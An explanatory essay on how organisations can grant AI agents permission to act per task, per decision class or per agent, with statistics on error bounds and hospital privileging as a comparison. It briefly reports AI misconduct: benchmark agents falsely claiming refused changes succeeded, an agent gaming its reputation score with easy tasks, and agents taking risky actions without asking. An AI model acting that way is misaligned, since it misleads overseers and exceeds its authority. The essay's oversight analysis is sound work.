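# Granularity of Trust: Granting AI Agents Permission to Act by Task, Decision Class or Agent

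## What a permission can attach to

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and memory that let it take actions as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write software, update customer records and reply to complaints. Every organisation that runs an agent has to decide which actions it may take without a person approving them first. A permission is the authority to take such an action, and it can attach to a single task, a class of similar decisions, or the agent as a whole.

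The choice between these units depends on transfer, which is how well performance in one class of decisions predicts performance in another. If an agent that handles refunds well can be expected to handle account closures well, an organisation can check only the refunds and permit both. Otherwise, it has to check the closures too.

### A customer-service agent

An online shop might have an agent that issues refunds under $100, changes customers' addresses and closes accounts. The benchmark τ-bench tests agents on similar work. Its retail agent follows a written policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), that lets it cancel orders, arrange returns and edit a customer's default address. Before any consequential change, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. But the customer may have good reason to want the refund,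 and an agent that waits for their yes still acts without the shop's approval.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive each week and an employee needs three minutes to check each one. The figures below are invented, and the shop would not know the error rates at the start.

| Decision class | Requests per week | Error rate | Wrong decisions per week | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds under $100 | 700 | 1% | 7 | Loss of under $100 each |
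| Address changes | 250 | 2% | 5 | Possible until a parcel ships |
| Account closures | 50 | 10% | 5 | Difficult |
| All | 1,000 | 1.7% | 17 | |

A task is one assignment with a definite end, such as one customer's complaint. Under permission per task, an employee reads each request and decides whether to release it to the agent. The agent's authority ends when that request is settled. The reading takes 50 hours a week, more than a full-time job, but it lets the employee hold back a closure that looks odd, and a permission granted by mistake harms only one customer. The protection is incomplete because the employee sees the request but not what the agent will do with it.

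A decision class is a set of similar decisions that the shop judges and permits together. If the shop permits only small refunds, employees still spend 15 hours checking 300 requests, and seven mistakes go uncaught, at a total cost of less than $700. Permitting address changes as well cuts the checking to two and a half hours but lets through five wrong addresses, any of which could send a parcel to a thief. Beyond this checking, the shop needs a separate track record (the checked outcomes of past decisions) for each class, which builds slowly for closures because only 50 arrive a week. Someone also has to draw the boundaries between classes, which is difficult because an agent could split a $180 refund into two of $90, and a new address followed by a refund may be a fraud that can't be detected from either decision alone.

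Permission per agent covers everything the agent's tools can do, and would extend to any tool the shop adds next month. Nobody checks anything in advance, so all 17 mistakes go through, including five wrong account closures. The grant would rest on one overall record, which would look excellent because 98.3% of decisions were correct, though most of them were refunds.

An organisation can mix the units. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work based on an attribute of the whole agent, such as a safety certification or a reputation score. In high-stakes domains, they would limit access to the immediate task and end it afterwards. They warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, a variant of the problem with the shop's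 98.3%. One remedy they suggest is to replace the single score with separate credentials for specific skills.

### Capability and permission

It makes sense to permit an agent to do only what it is capable of, but an organisation may choose to permit less. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from ExxonMobil that rates each system on two five-level scales, one for what it can technically do and one for what the company allows. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It can plan and run a whole repair from a stated goal, which puts it at level four, but the company runs it at level three, with a person approving consequential actions, because an unsupervised job to refill missing data can corrupt the systems that use it. Another system helps oil-field engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could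 carry out tasks at level three, but the company limits it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

This is a company's account of its own practice in two cases, with no figures on errors avoided, so it illustrates the distinction but doesn't prove that the levels were well chosen. The same reasoning applies to the shop, which might keep closures with its staff even if the agent's error rate on them fell to 1%, because it can't easily restore a closed account. It might also let a weaker agent issue $5 vouchers without approval.

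### Competence and conduct

Competence is how often the agent decides correctly in a given decision class; refunding the wrong order is a failure of competence. Conduct is whether the agent is honest, follows instructions and stays within its authority. An agent fails on conduct if, for example, it tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the payment system has just rejected it.

Research on trust has long made a similar distinction. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to rely on machines, describes three bases of trust. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works, which corresponds to integrity in a person, and purpose is why its designers built it, which corresponds to benevolence. Competence belongs under performance, and conduct falls mostly under process. Lee and See add that performance depends on the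 task and the situation, whereas trust based on process is trust in the agent itself rather than in its particular actions. If that held for AI agents, an organisation could judge conduct once for each agent and competence separately for each class of decision.

Whether it holds is an open question, and one recent benchmark gives reason for doubt. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models three times each on 41 tasks in a simulated company, where a gateway recorded every change the agents attempted and let none take effect. The researchers counted violations, such as false claims that a refused change had succeeded, and separately counted the runs in which the agent did its job. GPT-6 Astra and Nova Pro had nearly the same violation rate, 22% and 23% of answered runs, but Astra did the work correctly in 88 runs and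 Nova Pro in 30. An agent can therefore have a clean record of conduct and still get little done.

Conduct also varied with the kind of work. On refunds and order support, GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in 18 runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18. Astra did worse on questions involving confidential fields and planted false documents, with violations in 12 of its 36 runs compared with 3 of Opus 5.5's. The refund figures come from only six tasks, which the researchers designed to tempt an agent into misconduct, so they don't show how often it would happen in ordinary business. Believing a planted falsehood is also arguably poor judgement rather than dishonesty. Still, a shop that judged Opus 5.5 by how well it protected confidential scores would have been wrong about how it handled refunds.

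An average measure of an agent's competence can hide how it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They measured consistency, among other things, by running each task several times and computing (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at that task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

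Two agents with the same 10% error rate on closures can therefore need different permissions. If one mishandles every account with a gift-card balance and no others, the shop can put those accounts in a separate class and leave them to staff. If the other makes errors at random, the shop has no such class to separate. Rabanser and colleagues also leave harm out of their overall score, because an average would hide a rare disaster.

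### What counts as the same agent

Granting permission per agent assumes that the organisation can identify the agent it has permitted. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes the model, whose trained weights stay the same until someone retrains it, from the agent, a configured deployment with its own instructions, persona and tool access. The shop could install a newer model, reword the refund policy or add a tool for store credit, and still call the result "the support agent".

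*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks whether an agent whose model has been replaced has migrated or died. It defines the lasting agent by its identity, memory and code, so the model is replaceable. That definition works for a user who wants an assistant to pick up a half-finished job, but less well for the shop, because the old model made the decisions in the agent's track record. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) separates the claim that a model performs well from the claim that the agent behaves as it did before the switch. A new model could beat the old one on average and still close accounts that the old one would have left open. One of the paper's checks compares the agent's decisions with known correct answers, and the shop could do something similar by running last month's settled requests through the new version.

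The organisation may not control these changes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, while different companies often controlled the model, the software around it and the deployment. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, selects the model automatically. Agents that learn on the job can change even when nothing is replaced. *Governable Individuals* (2026) observes that the scope of ordinary delegated credentials is fixed when they are granted, and that abilities the agent acquires later never trigger a new authorisation.

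Smaller units have the same problem, because a permission for refunds is also based on the old model's record. But they limit how much depends on that record, and the shop can recheck the riskiest class first.

### Trust that fits the agent

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, and a permission is a formal kind of reliance. Lee and See offer four terms for how well trust fits what is trusted.

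Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little leads to disuse, as when the shop keeps checking every refund after 10,000 correct ones. Resolution is how finely trust varies with differences in capability, so the trust of a manager who is equally comfortable with error rates of 1% and 10% has very low resolution. Functional specificity is how much trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows short-term changes, such as a bad week after a model update.

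The unit of permission limits how far an organisation can act on trusting an agent more with some functions than others. The shop's manager may know that closures go wrong more often than refunds, but if permission is granted per agent, she can act on that only by withdrawing the agent's permission to do anything.

Matching trust to an agent's reliability does not guarantee better results. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites conflicting findings, and work showing that this calibration makes no difference when person and machine do well and badly on the same cases. If the shop's staff miss the same fraudulent closures as the agent, sending closures to staff gains nothing. The report also says that people may sensibly rely on a machine that does a job worse than they would, if that frees them for something more important. The shop might accept a few more wrong addresses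 to give its staff time for the closures.

### How much autonomy, and over what

An organisation also chooses how independently the agent works, separately from what the permission covers. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, such as a shop employee who handles a complaint and asks the agent to look up the order. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent and gives advice when asked. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it can't clear or reaches an action that needs sign-off. An observer can read the log and press an emergency stop.

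Nothing in the scale says what a level applies to. The shop's staff could be observers for small refunds, approvers for address changes and operators for closures, all with one agent on the same afternoon. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) writes the separation into a specification, in which an agent may have permission to take part in an action while a separate level restricts how independently it may proceed. ("Permission" is broader there, since it can include actions that still need a person's approval.)

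Existing products vary in this way. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at level one and the "deep research" mode of the same product at levels three to five. They also found four browser agents that ask for approval only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Some recent designs go further. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) sets autonomy separately for each skill, and *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) sets it for each class of task.

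Feng and colleagues propose a certificate for the agent as a whole. An outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. This scheme grants permission per agent but defines "agent" strictly, and its drawback is that every new tool requires a new review.

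### Kinds of evidence about transfer

The shop can't determine from any single body of evidence how well its agent's record on refunds predicts its record on closures. It can use statistical theory to calculate how many checked decisions a given degree of confidence requires and what it gains by letting one class's record inform its estimate for another, but it can't use the theory to determine how similar the two classes are.

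Hospitals check the clinician and each procedure separately. They and aviation authorities have had decades to adjust their permissions in response to serious mistakes. Their rules show what an institution can sustain in practice, but they were written for people, whose skills may be correlated differently from a model's. Studies of human experts measure those correlations directly, but they also cover only people.

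Comparisons across benchmarks can show whether AI models that are strong on one kind of task tend to be strong on others, but the model the shop has bought could still have a serious weakness. Training experiments give better evidence about causes, since researchers change what a model learns on one task and watch its behaviour on others, though the training may be unlike anything a business would do. Research on how people place trust and give approval helps in judging whether the shop's staff would run a fine-grained scheme well, but is less useful for judging whether the agent deserves the permission. The records of AI systems that already have permission to make certain kinds of decision match the shop's position most closely. However, companies choose what to publish from those records, and they tend to start by permitting the decisions they expect to go well.

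## How much evidence each unit of permission needs

Suppose the shop's staff have checked 20 account closures and the agent got every one right. An agent that closes the wrong account one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of producing that record, so 20 correct decisions can't rule out a 10% error rate. The shop needs to work out which error rates a clean record does rule out.

### Records without errors

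If an agent has the same probability *p* of making an error on every case, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true rate were higher than this bound, the agent would get all *n* cases right less than 5% of the time. Above about 30 cases, the bound is close to 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication to remember this rule.

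At the volumes in the shop's original example, clean records would build up as follows.

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound | Time for refunds (700 a week) | Time for closures (50 a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Less than a day | 3 days |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.5 days | 5 weeks |
| 299 | 1.0% | 3 days | 6 weeks |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 4 weeks | 60 weeks |

(One review of an AI system in Utah covered 250 patients, which is why that figure is in the table.)

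Permission per task needs no prior record, because an employee decides on each request separately. For permission per agent, 299 cases drawn at random from all the agent's work, with no errors among them, would show with 95% confidence that its overall error rate is below 1%. Permission per class needs 299 such cases for every class, so a shop with twelve classes would have to check 3,588. Rare classes cause the longest delays because their cases accumulate slowly, and hospitals have the same problem with clinicians who seldom perform a procedure.

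Even 3,588 clean cases may be too few. If all twelve classes had error rates just above 1%, each would have a 5% chance of passing, and there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed. To keep that chance below 5%, the shop would need 546 clean cases per class, or 6,552 in all.

The number of cases needed also rises quickly once errors appear. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests AI control policies on tasks such as steering a simulated robot, gives the number of trials needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. At the shop's 1% bar and 95% confidence, a single error raises the requirement from 299 cases to 473. The shop can't avoid this by restarting the count after each error, since even an agent with a 2% error rate will eventually get 299 in a row right.

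All of this depends on staff catching every error. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set this condition for any claim based on a clean operating history. If staff catch only half the errors, 299 apparently clean cases show that the error rate is below 2%, not 1%. Inattentive reviewers may catch fewer than half.

### What one overall score hides

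Keeping a single record for the whole agent requires much less evidence, but it measures only an average. If 950 of 1,000 decisions are refunds with an error rate of 0.2% and 50 are account closures with an error rate of 10%, the shop should expect 1.9 wrong refunds and 5 wrong closures, an overall error rate of 0.69%. The agent would pass a 1% limit even though its error rate on closures is ten times that limit.

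Checking more cases at random adds evidence about closures only slowly. A sample of 299 would contain about 15 closures, and even if the agent got all 15 right, the upper bound on its error rate for closures would still be 18%. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of work. If a price rise led more customers to leave, and closures grew to 200 in every 1,000 decisions, the overall error rate would be 2.16%, although the agent had not got worse at any type of decision.

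Real models show differences of this kind. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) analysed one model's results on about 100 tasks in each of five business settings. The model completed 46% of the consulting tasks and 64% of the retail tasks, and averaged 52% across all five settings. These rates are for long tasks on a hard benchmark, not for simple refunds, but a company that relied on the average would have overestimated the model in consulting and underestimated it in retail.

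In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter describes finding the same problem in a system he built for small game studios. Early versions kept one trust score per agent, and agents that had earned trust on routine work then carried out new and risky actions without asking. He replaced the single score with a separate record for each agent in each category of work. This is a developer's account of his own product, with no outside test.

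Permission for a whole agent also covers mistakes that nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper bound on the chance that an agent's next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. They applied it to about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. Getting the bound below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, whereas 29 cases without an error are enough to put an ordinary error rate below 10%. Using an AI judge for most of the checking cut the number of sessions that needed a verified label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943. The shop should need fewer cases, because an agent with three tools can fail in far fewer ways than a coding agent, but it would need more each time it added a tool.

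### Borrowing evidence from similar classes

An organisation with good records in several classes may not have to start from nothing in the next one. Partial pooling estimates a class's error rate partly from its own record and partly from the records of similar classes. The organisation starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible it considers each error rate before looking at the new class. A common choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret this prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* cases. After *n* new cases with *r* errors, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

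The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 5.7% after 50 clean cases in a new class. If similar classes justify Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, the bound after the same 50 cases is 2.0%, and the shop would reach 1% after 200 clean cases instead of 298. A shop that certified six classes separately and used this prior for the other six would check 2,994 cases instead of 3,588, or about a sixth fewer. That reduction is useful, but granting permission per class would still require a lot of checking.

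The saving is valid only if the shop, before looking at the new class's record, has no reason to expect its error rate to be higher or lower than those of the known classes. Classes on the same subject can fail this test. Refunds between $100 and $200 involve the same policy and tool as refunds under $100, but they may attract more fraud. Account closures involve a different tool and different rules, so the refund record is a poor guide to them. The known classes must also be representative. If the shop permitted its easiest classes first, a prior based on them would underestimate the error rates of the rest.

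The prior deserves more weight when error rates vary less among the known classes. If their true rates have mean *m* and variance *v*, the matching prior is worth *a* + *b* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1 cases. With a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, that is about 100 cases, as in Beta(1, 99). With a standard deviation of three points, it is only 10. If the agent then makes five errors in its first 50 cases of a new class, the shop would estimate its error rate there at 4% with the 100-case prior and 8.5% with the 10-case prior, which is much closer to the 10% that the staff observed. The shop has to estimate the variance from its records, where observed rates vary more than the true rates because of chance. With three or four known classes, any estimate will be rough.

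When a record has no errors, a weak prior can also produce a less cautious estimate than a strong one. The prior with the three-point spread, Beta(0.1, 9.9), describes an agent that is almost perfect in most classes and bad in a few. Fifty clean cases are good evidence that the new class isn't one of the bad ones, and the bound falls to about 1%, compared with 2.0% under Beta(1, 99). Winkler and his co-authors show how large the effect can be with a new contrast agent for X-rays, which had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior based on the old contrast agent's known risk, with only as much weight as data from 28 patients, lowers it to 0.11%.

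An organisation that isn't sure of its prior can try several and use the least favourable result. Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out such worst cases for safety-critical software in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

Researchers who evaluate AI models have begun to pool data across categories because, like the shop, they have few checked answers in each one. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two models on three tests, one of which has few questions. Ordinary resampling missed a real difference between the models, and pooling reduced the noise from the short test. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) borrows its method from surveys that have large samples overall but few people in each district.

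Another approach, from *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026), relies less on similarity between classes. It gains precision from what their measurements share, such as an automated grader. If the classes have less in common than expected, the estimates are less precise but still valid.

### Errors that repeat

So far, every case has counted as independent. But if the agent misreads the rule on gift cards once, it will probably do so every time, so staff will learn little more from ten gift-card refunds than from one.

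Suppose 300 clean cases came in 30 batches of ten, with each batch made up of requests about one faulty product. If the correlation between outcomes in the same batch is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (10 − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. When ρ is 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large, so the 300 cases provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

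This factor follows from a formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive for repeated tests of an agent. The formula splits the uncertainty into a part due to chance in each attempt, which more attempts reduce, and a part due to differences between tasks, which only more tasks reduce. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, treating the results as 400 independent cases made the standard error 2.9 times too small. The shop would make the same mistake if it ran last month's closures through the agent 20 times and counted every run as an independent case.

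A clean record can't be used to estimate the correlation, because it has no errors to check for clustering. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that once an assessor allows for dependence, a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few.

The practical remedy is to count groups of related decisions instead of individual decisions. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI method for qualifying agents for business work, keeps together cases from the same customer, account or site. The shop could count each faulty product as one case, which would give it 30 cases and an upper bound of 9.5%. That bound would be too pessimistic unless the outcomes in each batch were perfectly correlated, but calculating it doesn't require guessing the correlation.

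### Which class a case belongs to

Permission per class also depends on where the shop draws the boundaries, because every case belongs to many classes at once. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose the agent has handled 2,000 small refunds without an error, including 40 on orders paid for with a gift card, and three of those 40 followed a change of address. The next request is for a $90 refund on a gift-card order from a customer who changed address yesterday. The upper bound on the error rate for this request is 0.15% if it counts as a small refund, 7.2% if it counts as a gift-card refund, and 63% if it counts as a gift-card refund after a change of address.

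All of these figures are correct. The narrowest class most closely resembles the request but contains almost no evidence, while the widest has plenty of evidence about requests that may differ in some way that matters. Partial pooling is a compromise that counts the three closest cases fully and the others in part. The shop still has to judge which features matter. The risk of fraud is a good reason to separate out recent address changes, but the shop has no reason to separate requests by day of the week.

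Ladkin and Littlewood give an example of a feature that nobody would have thought to separate. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The developer leaves the mode out of the operating history because it isn't part of normal use. If a customer's new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there despite an excellent record. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the future mix of inputs must be identical to the mix in the record, not just similar. Hardly any business could meet that standard, so a shop that relies on its record accepts a risk that the bound leaves out.

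A decision class can also depend on the agent's own confidence. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. They accepted an answer if the agent's stated confidence was high enough and assumed that a clinician would review the rest. An agent running on GPT-5.4 and one running on Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the GPT-5.4 agent needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the Sonnet 5 agent 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes, so it could take a larger class of decisions alone. An organization that sets permissions this way has to fix the cut-off first and then test it on new cases. Otherwise it will choose whichever cut-off happened to look best.

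### Records that age

An agent's record from last spring may not show how often it makes mistakes now, because customers' requests change, fraudsters adapt and suppliers replace models. As Li and colleagues point out, if an error rate could change arbitrarily from one case to the next, past cases would give no information about future ones. Real agents are more stable than that, but an old case still deserves less weight than a recent one.

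Giving old cases less weight limits how much evidence a record can provide. If the shop checks 50 closures a week and reduces the weight of earlier cases by 20% each week, its record will never count for more than 250 cases. Even if the agent never makes a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate will stay at or above 1.2%. Slower discounting would allow a lower bound, but the shop would take longer to notice a decline in the agent's performance.

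Once a category has gone unused for a week, Schachter's system discounts its record by 5% a day, which halves the record's weight in about two weeks. He reports that after a model update made one agent's emails worse, this discounting removed its permission to send them within two weeks. But the rule as he describes it applies only to unused categories, so users' rejections, which count double, may have contributed more to the loss of permission. The system also grants permission early, since twelve approvals without a rejection meet its thresholds for trust and uncertainty but leave an upper bound of 22% on the error rate. A further check on the stakes can still block an action.

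Further training raised the success rate of the model Milletarì and Kundu analysed from 48% to 62% on banking support, but its measured success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls were probably due to chance. The shop could treat the old version's record as a prior for the new one, as it would with a similar class. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) points to methods for doing this when evidence suggests the new system improves on the old. For smaller changes, such as a reworded prompt, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a few trials how much one system's performance varies with its settings. If performance hardly varies, the shop can keep most of the old record's weight.

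### Decisions that no record can clear

The expected harm of a decision is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm the error does, so the same error rate matters more for an account closure than for a small refund. For refunds under $100, a 1% error rate costs the shop at most $1 per decision. If wrongly closing an account loses $2,000 of business, the same rate costs $20 per closure. Reducing that to $1 would take an error rate of 0.05%, and the shop would need 5,990 clean cases to show it, which is more than two years of closures. For an action that could do $1 million of damage, such as deleting the customer database, the shop would need about three million clean cases to show the same expected cost of $1.

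The upper bound is a cautious figure, so it can mislead when the shop compares the agent with its staff. After 299 clean cases and with a uniform prior, the agent's expected error rate is 0.33%, a third of the 1% bound. If the staff's average error rate is 0.5%, comparing it with the agent's bound would favour the staff unfairly. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods this way, and adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. A shop that wants the expected harm over all twelve classes should therefore add up expected rates instead of bounds.

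Some reliability requirements are too strict to verify by testing, however the necessary evidence is calculated. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the last few are so rare that each would take many years to appear.

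Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which might apply to AI agents. If a system acts rarely but a tester can run it quickly, even extreme reliability may be testable. An agent that closes 50 accounts a week could work through thousands of simulated closures in a night. But someone would have to know the right answer to each one, and the simulated customers would have to resemble real ones, including those trying to deceive the agent. Many of the simulated cases would also be near-copies of each other, so thousands of them might provide only as much evidence as a few hundred distinct cases. Simulation could plausibly show the shop that the agent's error rate is as low as 0.05%, but it is much harder to believe that it could establish a rate of one in a million.

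When the possible harm has no limit, more testing can't solve the problem. Li and colleagues note that an event too rare to appear in any sample could still account for most of the expected harm. An organisation may therefore set a ceiling on permission for some decisions, such as requiring a person's approval however good the agent's record becomes. ExxonMobil sets such a ceiling by refusing to let an agent choose equipment sizes for oil wells. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a milder version, in which an agent must stay within a separate limit on severe failures as well as meet its target for overall reliability.

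The ceiling on an action's error rate can rise if mistakes do less harm. Suppose the shop suspended closed accounts for 30 days before deleting them, and customers noticed most mistakes in that time, reducing the average cost of a mistake from $2,000 to $50. An error rate of 2% would then keep the expected harm to $1 per closure, and the shop would need 149 clean cases instead of 5,990 to show that the error rate was within the ceiling.

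## Hospitals: one check on the person, another on each procedure

A surgeon at an American hospital needs two separate approvals before she operates. Credentialing is the hospital's check of her identity, licence, training and history. Privileging is its decision on which procedures and kinds of care she may provide there. Credentialing applies to the person, and each privilege covers something close to a decision class, so hospitals have long experience of combining the two. They have much less evidence than the online shop, since a surgeon might perform as many operations in a year as the shop's agent makes decisions in two days.

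The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the conditions that hospitals must meet to receive Medicare payments. Private accreditors, the best known being the Joint Commission, inspect hospitals against standards matched to those conditions. The Commission rewrote its standards for 2026, and Vargas, in *Joint Commission Update 2026*, reports that the number of hospital requirements fell from 1,551 to 774. For medical staff, though, the rewrite mostly changed the numbering, and *Accreditation 360* (2025), a Joint Commission briefing for hospitals, describes the expectations as unchanged, with no new concepts.

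### Getting permission to operate

Suppose a general surgeon has just finished her training and applies to a hospital. Under current Joint Commission standards, the hospital checks her licence and training with the organisations that provided them. It searches the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and restrictions on clinicians. It also asks a doctor in her field who knows her work about her medical knowledge, technical skill, judgement, communication, interpersonal skills and professionalism.

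Some of those qualities concern conduct more than competence, and a bad history affects the whole application. If another hospital has restricted her privileges against her will, she usually can't use the fast-track process, whichever procedure the restriction concerned. She also can't get the temporary privileges, lasting up to 120 days, that hospitals may grant to new applicants while the committees deliberate.

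She then lists the procedures she wants to perform, such as gallbladder removal, hernia repair and colonoscopy (examining the large bowel with a flexible camera). Her department head reviews the list, typically followed by a credentials committee and the medical staff's executive committee, but only the hospital's governing body can grant the privileges. CMS's *Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004), a letter to hospital inspectors, states that her ability to perform each activity "must be assessed and not assumed". Certification by a specialty board isn't enough on its own for any privilege. The hospital also can't grant a privilege for something it doesn't do, however skilled she is.

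A clinician's first cases under a new privilege get closer attention, which the Joint Commission calls focused professional practice evaluation. It is required for every privilege a clinician newly requests, and Vargas notes that board certification, experience and reputation do not exempt anyone. A surgeon who had repaired 1,000 hernias elsewhere would still have to show that she could do it at the new hospital. The main method is proctoring, in which a colleague observes the first cases or reviews them afterwards. Stanford Health Care's *Initial Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (IFPPE) for New Providers, New Privileges* (2024) gives every newcomer provisional status until the evaluation is complete, and lets the hospital extend the period if the newcomer has seen too few patients.

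A few proctored cases can't establish a low error rate. If a department observed five hernia repairs and all went well, the 95% upper bound on the surgeon's failure rate would still be 45%. Proctoring still makes sense because the hospital already has evidence from years of supervised training. Another experienced surgeon who watches the operation also sees hesitation and near misses, which a count of good and bad outcomes leaves out.

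### Keeping privileges and adding to them

After proctoring, the hospital begins ongoing professional practice evaluation. Each department chooses what data to collect, and the hospital uses the results to decide whether to continue, limit or revoke any privilege. The written standards set no interval for these reviews, but HortySpringer (2012), a law firm, cites guidance in which the Commission expected them more often than once a year, preferably every six months. A single incident or a worrying trend can trigger another focused evaluation.

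Until the end of 2025, the Joint Commission's standards included a note that a decision to monitor a clinician should not affect her other privileges in good standing. After a surgeon had a bad run of colonoscopies, the hospital would therefore have monitored her colonoscopies but not her hernia repairs. The 2026 wording omits the note, but hospitals probably still work this way, because the Commission says its expectations haven't changed. If a surgeon falsified records, though, that would cast doubt on everything she did.

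Privileges also expire. In 2004, CMS told hospitals to reappraise every clinician at least every 24 months, but CMS (2008) only recommends that interval. The Joint Commission allows up to three years unless the law sets a shorter period. At renewal, the hospital reviews how the clinician has performed there. If it restricts her privileges, she can appeal, and the hospital must report the restriction to the authorities where the law requires it.

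Suppose after three years she wants to repair hernias with a surgical robot. Her record in conventional repairs helps her case, but it doesn't give her the privilege. Stanford requires a new focused evaluation for any privilege a current staff member adds. The first step depends on whether she already knows how to use the robot. Credentialing Resource Center's *Developing a training-up policy for APPs* (2018), written for staff such as physician assistants, distinguishes proctoring from precepting. A proctor confirms an ability the clinician already has, while a preceptor teaches a new one and must be physically present.

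The guide also calls for some related experience before this teaching begins. A physician assistant who wants to do more in neurosurgery should already have assisted at brain and spinal operations. Experience with a similar class of procedure qualifies the assistant to learn under supervision, and permission to act alone comes later. Similarly, an organisation could give an AI agent with a good record on refunds a supervised trial on closures.

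A long absence weakens the case for permission even if nothing went wrong before it. At Stanford, the credentials committee can require newcomers who have been out of practice for a significant time to complete a short fellowship or formal course on top of the usual proctoring. Hospitals have no formula for how fast a surgical record loses its value, so the committee and the department head decide case by case.

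### Itemised lists and core bundles

Hospitals differ in how finely they divide a surgeon's work. Some list each operation separately, while others offer a bundle of "core" privileges. Credentialing Resource Center defines these as the activities that any appropriately trained, actively practising clinician in the specialty with good references would be competent to perform. A surgeon who wants privileges beyond the core must document additional training and experience.

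That definition assumes that skill at some operations largely carries over to others. This is plausible because everyone who completes a general surgery residency has had broadly similar training, so a surgeon who is good at the common operations has probably learned the others too. But she may have done one of them only twice, years ago. With an itemised list, the hospital has to consider that operation separately, and operating-room staff can see exactly what she may do.

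With a long list, the committee has to make judgements on little evidence. At the shop's standard of 299 clean cases per class, a surgeon with 30 privileges who operated 300 times a year would need 30 years to qualify for them all, so no hospital could staff its operating rooms that way.

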